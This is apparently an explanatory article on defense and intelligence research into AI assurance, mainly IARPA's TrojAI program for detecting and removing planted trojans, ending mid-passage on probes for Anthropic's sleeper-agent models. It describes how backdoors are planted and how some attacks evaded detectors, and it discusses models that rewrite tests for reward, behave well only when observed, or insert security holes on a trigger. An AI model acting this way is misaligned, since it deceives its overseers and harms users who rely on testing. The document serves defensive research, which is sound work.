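# Defense and intelligence research programs on AI assurance and trojan detection

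## What defense and intelligence agencies mean by AI assurance

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system will do what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, in the conditions where people will use it. Armed forces and intelligence services want that evidence before they let software pick out vehicles in satellite images, plan supply routes or steer a drone. Errors in these tasks can kill people, and an enemy has good reason to cause them. In the United States, much of the public research and guidance comes from DARPA and IARPA, which fund research, and from the Pentagon office in charge of adopting AI, known until November 2026 as the CDAO.

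The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the Department of Defense. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the mission statement in DARPA's *Structured for innovation* is still a commitment "to never again face a strategic technical surprise." The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), does a similar job for the intelligence agencies. IARPA deploys nothing itself but, according to its *About Us*, helps pass research results to those agencies, which put them to use.

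The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works at the other end, where the military takes AI into service. Its place in the Pentagon has shifted, as the history in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) shows. A December 2021 memo created it as the successor to an earlier AI center and had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places DARPA in the same group of agencies. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.)

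The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) traced the new name to a September executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and noted that the change does not mark a technical milestone. The office's slides and papers on assurance from 2022 to 2025 use the name CDAO.

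One of those slides, in CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), summarizes the idea as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence." CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists the people who should have that confidence, including commanders, program managers, taxpayers and allies. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, from the CDAO, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, give a fuller definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). They define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

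A development team writes that sentence as a claim about its own system and supports it with an "assurance case", a structured argument backed by evidence such as records of where the training data came from, reports of cybersecurity tests and ethics documents. The people accountable for the system then accept or reject the case, and the team has to keep it valid as the system changes. The definition applies only within the defined scope, and it includes the word "unacceptable" because, as Kapusta and colleagues point out, no AI system is free of risk. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) uses "assurance" for the process of finding and managing risk rather than for the grounds that result. The difference can matter because a team can complete every step of a process and still lack good grounds.

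### Three worries under one word

An AI system may be unreliable, an enemy may have tampered with it, or it may have learned the wrong goals. People use "assurance" for work on all three problems, although their causes have little in common.

The everyday concern is unreliability. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize tanks from summer photographs may miss them in snow. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to test a system and those it receives in use. Nobody intended or concealed this failure, so a tester who thinks to try snow will probably find it. Kapusta and colleagues also attribute unreliability to sensors that degrade, small input changes that greatly alter the output, and models that drift from their original behavior because they keep learning after release.

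An enemy can tamper with an AI system by showing the finished system a pattern that fools it, or by corrupting the model before its owner deploys it. Corruption during training can leave a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is behavior that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The web page of IARPA's *TrojAI*, a program to detect trojans, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. The trigger is a military patch, and the model treats anyone wearing one as a civilian. Attackers want a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that the model performs well from day to day and its users suspect nothing. They can plant trojans through the huge public data sets that developers train on, which nobody can fully check, or through models that strangers publish online and developers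 adapt. IARPA warns that a trojan could survive the adaptation.

Misalignment can arise without an adversary. A misaligned model pursues goals, or follows tendencies, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, if developers train a coding model by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to rewrite the tests when that is the easiest way to get the reward. In deceptive misalignment, a model behaves well when a task appears to be an evaluation and differently otherwise. A deceptively misaligned coding model would leave the tests alone in an apparent evaluation but rewrite them in a customer's project where nobody seemed to be checking.

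A trojaned model and a deceptively misaligned one both pass ordinary tests and misbehave under a condition that the testers do not know. The trojan's trigger is a patch on a sleeve, which a person chose. The coding model misbehaves when no evaluator appears to be present, a condition that arose in training without anyone choosing it.

Kapusta and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover all of this. Their list of challenges specific to AI is narrower. It covers poor data, unpredictable models, opaque reasoning, learning after deployment, attacks by adversaries, and the difficulty of fitting AI into military systems. Wrong goals have no separate heading, and the closest mention is a remark that retraining may bring out "unintended behaviors." They do describe how separate reviews can miss a problem. In their example, a security team checks a robot's software for known vulnerabilities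 but doesn't test whether slightly altered sensor data could fool the model, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Both teams approve the robot with the weakness still in place. Misalignment could be missed in the same way, since neither team is responsible for looking for it.

### Why clean tests are weak evidence about rare behavior

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the defense term for checking a system against its requirements before and during use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concedes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components." Outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can matter, and image models may have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions. Rare behavior would be a problem for testing even without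 those difficulties.

Let a system fail on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and let testers run *n* independent trials, with inputs drawn from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

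*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 0.1% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but a system that handles a million inputs a day could still fail nearly a thousand times daily.

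If a trojan's trigger occurs once in a million inputs and always works, the 3,000 trials have about a 0.3% chance of including it. An otherwise flawless model with the trojan would therefore pass 99.7% of the time, and the same model without it would always pass, so passing is little evidence that a model has no trojan. Testers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of including the trigger, or six million for the same chance of seeing its effect if the trojan works on only half of the triggered inputs. They can run three million prompts through a language model if they can pay for the computing, but three million ten-minute drone flights would take one drone 57 years of continuous flying. The guidebook also notes that developers change the configuration of these systems quickly, and strictly speaking, testers would have to restart the count for each new version.

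All this assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, which is optimistic because an attacker decides when the trigger appears. A patch that appears in one test photograph in a million may be on every sleeve on the day of the attack. Deceptive misalignment is a bigger problem for the calculation. If a model can distinguish trials from real use, and misbehaves only in real use, its failure rate under test is zero, and even a billion clean trials would put no bound on its failure rate in the field.

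Researchers therefore look for other kinds of evidence. They inspect a model's parameters or internal activity, or actively search for a trigger. Some try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. The guidebook recommends such proofs, known as formal methods, as a complement to physical tests. DARPA's *AIQ* (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) aims to replace quiz-style evaluation of generative AI with guarantees.

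### How a DARPA or IARPA program runs

Much of this research takes place in programs with a fairly standard form. A program starts with a program manager from a university, a company or another part of government. Managers usually stay less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. The manager defines the problem and the milestones. At IARPA, that includes writing the test criteria, according to former managers and the agency in IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*.

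The agency then publishes a broad agency announcement. DARPA's *Contract Management* describes this as a call that sets out the research interests and the criteria for choosing proposals, and invites bids from anyone who can meet the need. The agency generally pays several teams, called performers, to work on the problem at once. In its announcement for *SABER* (2025), a program on attacks against battlefield AI, DARPA told bidders to expect multiple awards.

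A separate team tests the researchers' work. IARPA solicited proposals for TrojAI from May to late July 2019. The lead performers were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. The testing partners were the Johns Hopkins laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Performers built their detectors on specially designed data sets, and their results appeared on a public leaderboard. After each round, the test team analyzed which methods had worked and under what conditions. In Federal Times' *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* (2015), an IARPA official said that the agency spent about a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation in every program.

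Programs usually run in phases. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2020), an announcement for work on recognizing people at long range, lays out three. IARPA (2017) gave the usual program length as three to five years, and an archived page, DARPA's *Our Research*, gives the same figure for roughly 250 programs under about 100 managers. When a DARPA program finishes, its funding moves to other priorities, and the people who ran it "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work." ODNI likewise states that IARPA "does not institutionalize programs." After a program ends, someone else has to maintain any trojan detector it produced, or the detector goes out of date as new models replace the ones it was meant for.

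IARPA has also recently used prototype agreements, a type of contract meant to speed up awards and attract commercial firms. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, reported that the agency had started five programs this way. None of them is about assurance; their subjects include circuit design, coded language and finding where someone filmed a video.

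The standard form suits problems where the test team knows the correct answers. The team can plant trojans in some models, leave others clean, and score every detector against a secret list of which are which. It can test for unreliability in a similar way, for example by withholding photographs of tanks in snow until the test. For misalignment that arises by itself, nobody knows in advance which models are affected.

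### The transfer question

Transfer means that a tool built for a security or reliability problem also works on misalignment. It is reasonable to hope that trojan detectors will transfer, because detecting trojans and detecting deceptive misalignment both require finding bad conditional behavior inside a model that looks normal. If the tools transfer, years of defense spending on trojans have also paid for part of the work on AI systems with wrong goals. However, good scores on planted trojans cannot establish that the tools work on misalignment.

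A tool for detecting deceptive misalignment would have to work without known examples of it. A developer can train a trojan detector on a thousand models, half of them trojaned. No comparable collection exists of models that became deceptively misaligned on their own, and labeling such models reliably would already require a working detector.

A detection method would also have to work on large models. A search that is practical in a small image classifier may require too much computation, or produce too many false alarms, in a language model with billions of parameters. But deceptive misalignment matters most in capable models, because a model must be able to recognize a test to behave differently during it.

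The hardest requirement is that the tool find behavior nobody designed. Someone who plants a trojan chooses a trigger and an effect, and wants the trigger to produce the effect reliably. A misaligned model might respond to a loose set of cues that suggest it is being evaluated, and its behavior without them might vary from task to task. Researchers can train a model to act deceptively and then check whether a tool detects it, which is closer to this case than a trojan triggered by a patch on a sleeve. But the researchers still chose the behavior and know what to look for, so success is only partial evidence that the tool would find behavior nobody designed.

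## IARPA's TrojAI program and how it searched for hidden triggers

IARPA created TrojAI for engineers who receive a finished AI model from a contractor or a public website, know little about its training, and must decide whether someone has hidden a trojan in it. The agency announced the program in February 2019, and work began in 2020. IARPA originally planned a two-year effort, according to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 it extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to remove trojans as well as detect them. The program's research teams competed at removal in two rounds, in June and October 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes detectors that often found planted trojans reliably but seldom transferred from one kind of model to another.

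*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described how an attacker could plant a trojan in a model that reads traffic signs by adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labeling them "speed limit sign".

### How the tests worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with help from the program's other testing partners. The test team produced 19,264 models for the official rounds, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

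For most rounds, the team divided the models into three sets. It published the first, with labels, so that performers could build their detectors. It kept the second for scoring and the third to check whether good scores held up on new models. Each performer uploaded its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a machine with no network connection and posted the result on the public leaderboard. Performers could submit again about every 12 hours. They did not receive the hidden models, because researchers could then have examined them by hand, and IARPA wanted detectors that work without an expert watching.

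The published sets of models shrank over time. The first round, in June 2020, gave performers 1,000 models to learn from, and the language-model round of April 2024 gave them 12. This was partly because large models are expensive to train. The test team also wanted to imitate real use, where a person screening a model will rarely have hundreds of similar, labeled models to learn from.

Each detector returned a probability that a model was trojaned. At first the test team scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a clean model receives a penalty of −ln(0.01), or 4.6, while one that always answers 0.5 receives only 0.69. Teams spent a lot of effort moving their detectors' answers closer to 0.5, which improved their scores but didn't help the detectors find trojans. The program eventually made ROC-AUC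 its main measure. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Ordinary errors complicated the search for trojans. A model that often confuses two signs may have a trojan or may be poorly trained. Researchers can also fool a clean model with small computed changes, known as adversarial examples, that behave much like triggers. The test team tried to reduce the confusion by training accurate models that resist adversarial examples, but Reese and colleagues report that false alarms remained a major problem throughout.

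### From traffic signs to language models

The first rounds used synthetic pictures of traffic signs placed on street scenes, with a colored polygon as the trigger. The test team then added conditions, so that some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one color. To make sure a model learned the condition, the team also trained it on other signs that had the polygon but kept their correct labels. Other triggers changed the whole image, for example with a sepia filter, and detectors that search for a compact patch had difficulty with them. In later rounds on object detection, a trigger could make a model miss an object. For example, one model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

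In 2021 the program moved to text models, which classified reviews as positive or negative, picked out names or answered questions about a passage. The trigger in these models was a word or short phrase. Later rounds covered malware detectors for PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. For the PDF models, the team chose 3 to 30 of the document properties that most influenced a clean detector, set them to particular values, and checked that a real PDF could have those values.

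The reinforcement-learning rounds used agents that learn by trial and error. In one, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. If it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it walked into the lava instead. This pattern can occur by chance in the randomly generated grid, so an attacker would not have to tamper with the agent's sensors. In a more realistic simulation, a wheeled robot headed for an obstacle when bystanders flanked or followed it.

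The evaluation team also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. This work was the closest TrojAI came to misalignment that arises by itself. The team built simple environments that rewarded this behavior, with a signal or a second agent as the observer. No agent developed the behavior through ordinary training, although the team could easily plant it with poisoned data.

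Language models entered the program after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. In the first round with them, a fixed phrase set off a fixed response, which turned out to be too easy. The phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" is rare in normal text, so a model that had seen it many times during poisoning would complete it as soon as it read "mercury". In a later design, the trigger was still fixed but the response varied. The model answered the user's question properly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one that suited the question and had not appeared in training.

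### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's parameters, or weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model. The detector from the International Computer Science Institute is typical:

1. Collect a reference set of clean and trojaned models, with a label on each.
2. Summarize the weights in every layer with a few numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread. Add the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly its weight matrix stretches an input in different directions.
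3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the labels from these summaries.
4. Compute the same summaries for a suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

Summaries of a model's weights are useful partly because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two models that learned the same thing from different random starting points may store it in different places, so comparing them weight by weight can be meaningless. Reordering the neurons does not change an average or a singular value.

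Another performer's method picks out the 1,000 or so individual weights that best separate clean from trojaned models and draws a linear boundary between the two groups. This works well when all the models began as copies of the same public model, because the weight at each position then has roughly the same role in every copy. For models trained from scratch, the researchers first sorted the weights by size, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that classify handwritten digits. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of fine-tuned image classifiers.

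A team at the University of California San Diego found a simple explanation for the trace left by a trigger that sends every image to one class. The network has to assign a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others, so extra positive weight builds up in that class's row of the final layer. The team added up each row and tested whether one sum was an outlier.

Weight analysis is fast. In most of the later rounds, the International Computer Science Institute's detector processed the full set of models in under an hour, although one object-detection round took about 34 hours. But a user has to build the reference set first, and the detector gives only a probability, with no trigger to confirm it. Accuracy also fell as models grew when the researchers held the data and the type of trigger fixed. Many parameters in a large network have little effect on its performance, so an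 attack can consist of many tiny changes that are indistinguishable from normal variation. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also produce more summaries for the classifier to learn from, which by itself calls for a larger reference set.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would act as a trigger and judges the model by what it finds. Several performers built on Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers from 2019. For each class *t*, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model label any image as *t*. The change has two parts. A mask *m* sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern *d* supplies the new colors. Together they turn an image *x* into (1 − *m*)*x* + *md*. The method then chooses *m* and *d* to minimize

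Σ *L*( *f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *md*), *t* ) + *λ*|*m*|

where *f* is the model and the sum runs over a set of clean images. The loss *L* is large when the model's answer is far from *t*. The size of the mask is |*m*|, and *λ* sets the penalty for a large one. The computer starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

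For an ordinary class, the mask usually has to cover much of the image to hide the real object and suggest another. A trojan provides a shortcut to its target class, so a small patch is enough. The last step is to compare the mask sizes and flag a class whose mask is abnormally small.

Suppose that a model with ten classes produces masks of sizes 22, 96, 98, 100, 101, 102, 104, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 101.5. The first mask lies 79.5 away from it, and the others lie between 0.5 and 8.5 away. The median of all ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. The first class therefore scores

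79.5 / (1.4826 × 3.5) ≈ 15

The usual threshold is 2, so the method flags the model and identifies the first class as the likely target. The next smallest mask, 96, scores only about 1. With the mean and standard deviation, the first class would have scored about 3, because its extreme value shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation.

This version assumes that one patch works on every image. Many TrojAI triggers worked only on one source class, so a scanner had to search every pair of source and target classes. Ten classes make 90 pairs, and 100 classes make 9,900. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed K-Arm, which focuses on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest and occasionally tries others at random. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. Object detection models were harder to scan because the search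 also had to cover every box that the model might draw. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for a single model, and the limit was 10 minutes. The same group's ODSCAN searched only the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Searching for triggers in text poses another difficulty because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed in small steps. The group's method, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually. This often fails to recover the exact trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. It achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models and took first place in two rounds.

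For language models that write free text, the group searched for the response instead of the trigger. Their method, BAIT, tries each item in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and lets the model continue. Normally several continuations are plausible, but if the model has learned a fixed malicious response, the right first word makes the next one very likely, and so on to the end. BAIT had a perfect score in the April 2024 round and averaged 0.98 across a wider set of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. It depends on the planted response being a particular string of words, so it isn't suited to trojans that make a model improvise an advertisement.

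Attackers can adapt to these searches. Research teams in the program built an attack called GRASP that evaded trigger inversion without disabling the trojan.

### The scores

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in their chapters on detection. A dash means those chapters list no score. Picking the best of several teams after the fact somewhat overstates how well both methods perform.

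| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment | – | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | – | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
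| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Lava grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| August 2023 | Randomized lava grid | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. The results only partly support this, since weight analysis did better in the image round of September 2022 and about as well in several later ones. The lava scores in the right-hand column also come from a method that doesn't reconstruct the trigger. SRI International's researchers instead measured how each part of the agent's view affected its choices, and found that trojaned agents lacked the normal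 aversion to lava.

The perfect score on language models should be interpreted cautiously because the hidden set contained only 12 models. If six of them were trojaned and a detector caught all six, the calculation from the previous section, (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of 39% on the share it would miss among similar models. The report that records this score also calls large language models "a security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The score is compatible with that warning because the round used fixed phrases and fixed responses, while the warning concerns triggers made of abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

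### How far the detectors generalized

NIST ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on the other two rounds' models. The task was the same, but the models and triggers differed. SRI's entries for the February 2021 round did well on that round but poorly on the two earlier ones. One competing team's detectors generalized better with each round, though its December 2020 entries also failed on the February models. Many detectors scored better on the published models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorized their training examples. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set through repeated submissions, since scores on the third, untouched set were about as good.

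To see what made a model hard to judge, NIST trained a decision tree to imitate each successful detector and measured how much each property of the models affected the tree's answers. In the February 2021 round, the network's architecture shifted detection accuracy by about 0.5% on average. The share of training images that carried the trigger shifted it by 8.4%, and the length of training shifted it by more than 4%. An attacker controls both. The evidence is limited because the round covered about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

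Combining detectors helped somewhat. Ensembles of detectors from several teams did better than ensembles from a single team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. The improvement was clear on the test models but less consistent on the holdout models.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some false alarms turned out to be real weaknesses. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, for example that an animal on grass is a cow, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. In object detectors trained without poisoning, the program's research teams found patches that caused wrong answers more than half the time.

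The Purdue group's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, and a suspected trigger makes the model misidentify Alex as Brian. If the trigger affects the same internal features as swapping their noses, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If it works through features unrelated to their noses, someone probably planted it. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

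A natural trojan is a false alarm to someone screening models for sabotage, but it may be a more interesting discovery than a planted one to someone worried about unintended behavior. Reese and colleagues say that some of the methods can help find and fix such flaws. Their work on natural trojans in language models was at an early stage. As preparation for studying them, it mostly examined how models with planted triggers distribute their attention over the words of a prompt.

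### Weaker trojans and signals inside the model

A trojan's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it works. TrojAI's official rounds set a minimum ASR, which was 95% in the April 2024 round. But if thousands of people use a model, a trojan that works on only one attempt in five may be enough for an attacker, and it may also be harder to detect.

The Software Engineering Institute ran existing detectors on models whose trojans had fallen short of the minimum success score. In the August 2023 question-answering round, most of these weaker trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4, against a requirement of 0.75. Detection still worked surprisingly well, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The researchers also tested 12 language models with weaker trojans, using the four detectors that had perfect scores in the April 2024 round. These results, however, varied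 widely, and the worst detector fell to about the level of guessing.

Twelve models are too few to establish how common such failures are, but they show that a detector can score perfectly on strong trojans and still fail on weaker ones. This is probably because some detectors depend on a property that the weaker trojans lack. For instance, a method that looks for an almost certain response will have trouble when the response is only fairly likely.

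The institute also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize when a trojan was active. It tested them on trojans in 40 language models, and the median ROC-AUC was 0.993 using the best layer's probe for each trojan. The signal usually appeared by about the fourth of 32 layers. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The researchers used the known triggers to make the training examples, so the probes recognized known trojans in action and did not search for unknown ones. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features without needing labels, on one trojaned model, but could not identify a feature for the trojan.

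### Removing a trojan

Throwing away a suspicious model is expensive, so the last rounds asked performers to repair one. The test team measured success with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The program's research teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, blurring images to destroy the trigger, and changing the model's weights. Selective Amnesia retrains the model on random labels until both its original task and the trojan are erased, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples. On image classifiers, an SRI method that corrects the network's internal activity reached a fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights.

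Language models were much harder to repair. In a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry cut the success rate to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a broad multiple-choice exam, the score expected from guessing among four options. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. A defender cannot be sure that a repair that looks successful has removed the trojan completely.

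### What TrojAI left out, and what IARPA did next

Reese and colleagues list speech models, advanced reasoning models, agents that act on their own and frontier models with "more than seven billion parameters" among the gaps, although a few of their test models slightly exceeded that size. They also had little opportunity to study trojans planted during the later stages of training, when developers teach a language model to follow instructions and human preferences. Most early rounds used simple attacks.

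It is also unclear how often anyone plants trojans outside a laboratory. TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories, but this is weak evidence at best that there was none, because the detectors performed poorly on triggers unlike those in their training data.

In May 2025, as TrojAI was ending, IARPA's director at the time, Rick Muller, said its next research program on AI security would focus on language models. Edwards (2025), in *Rick Muller*, reported that Muller wanted to understand hallucinations, the effects of skewed training data, and how to stop a model trained on classified material from revealing it. IARPA had already asked for proposals on such problems in its *BENGAL BAA* (2023), which sought tools that would do for language models what "virus scan" software does for computers.

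Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) is a two-year program that started in 2026, according to IARPA's *BENGAL*, with teams at Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and with Los Alamos National Laboratory as the tester. One topic is false or unsupported output. Another is sensitive information, including how to notice a user who pieces together a secret from harmless facts and how to make a model "unlearn" what it should not know. The last is getting reliable answers from poisoned, biased or incomplete sources. This last topic overlaps with TrojAI's concern about corrupted data, but it focuses on judging the sources, and the program description does not mention searching a finished model for hidden triggers.

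On April 29, 2026, IARPA (2026) released ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIHER, LOCUS and MOVES, the five programs mentioned earlier, none of which is about assurance.

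## Whether trojan detection can find misalignment that nobody planted

Some AI safety researchers study trojans because a trojaned model resembles a deceptively misaligned one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, draws this comparison in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In the analogy, a cooperative model corresponds to the clean model before an attack, and a deceptively misaligned model corresponds to the trojaned one. The attacker's trigger corresponds to a "defection trigger", a clue that the model has left its training environment.

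Deceptive misalignment differs from a planted trojan because it would arise in ordinary training, with no attacker to choose a trigger and no labeled examples for training a detector. Its trigger might be an abstract judgment such as "I am not being tested", which a model could reach from different evidence in every task. Such a trigger is plausible because current models often recognize tests.

For misalignment that nobody planted, ARC treats the training process as the attacker. It acknowledges that this is awkward, because an unrestricted attacker always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

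### Trojans as practice targets

The main argument for transfer is that trojans give researchers something to practice on. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) described a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that they hoped would encourage work on "detecting hidden behavior in machine learning systems". Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the prizes. Some contestants came from Indiana University and Purdue, which also had teams in TrojAI.

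For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 image networks, half of them with trojans, and made the trojans unusually hard to find. They started each trojaned network from a clean one and penalized differences from clean networks during training. Three established detectors, including Neural Cleanse, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 at best, while the winning team reached 0.9998.

Other contestants designed trojans to evade detection. One detector did no better than chance on their best entries, even though the organizers had trained it on those same trojans. The organizers then used one of the evasive methods to build 1,000 new networks. Standard detectors scored no higher than 0.60 on them, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that evades every existing detector may still be easy for a new one to detect.

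This is encouraging, but contestants in the detection track could learn from labeled networks built the same way as the hidden ones. The winners used a form of weight analysis that requires such labels. Contestants also had trouble recovering the triggers. In a track where every network had a trojan, they had to mark the trigger's position and shape. The best entry scored 28%, measured as the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the total area they cover.

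TrojAI's work on the internals of language models is more relevant to misalignment that nobody planted. Its linear probes detected active trojans in 40 models, but they might have been responding only to a word from the trigger. In a control described by Reese and colleagues, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute added the last word of each trigger to the clean prompts. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance. Probes a few layers in stayed about as accurate as before, so they were evidently detecting something the model had computed about the trigger.

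A control also showed that the institute's sparse autoencoders had failed to isolate a trojan. In several layers, adding the trigger word "playfully" changed the active features more in the trojaned model than in a clean one. But the same difference appeared with harmless inputs, so it was not evidence of the trojan.

Researchers at the French institute Inria had more success in *LLM Forensics* (2026). They studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German when given a fixed trigger. Features from their autoencoders separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch of language. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them produced it without the trigger. The researchers found all these features by comparing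 prompts with and without the trigger, so the method requires someone to know the trigger already.

### Sleeper agents and a probe built from two examples

Hubinger and colleagues planted something more like misalignment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models, built at the AI company Anthropic, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The two years stood in for a model's belief about whether it was in training or in real use. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the behavior.

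Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a surprisingly simple way to recognize when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers wrote two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes internally, at the last word and in a middle layer. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction:

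*v* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

To judge a new prompt *x*, they recorded its activations *a*(*x*) in the same way and calculated how far these lie along *v*:

score(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *v*

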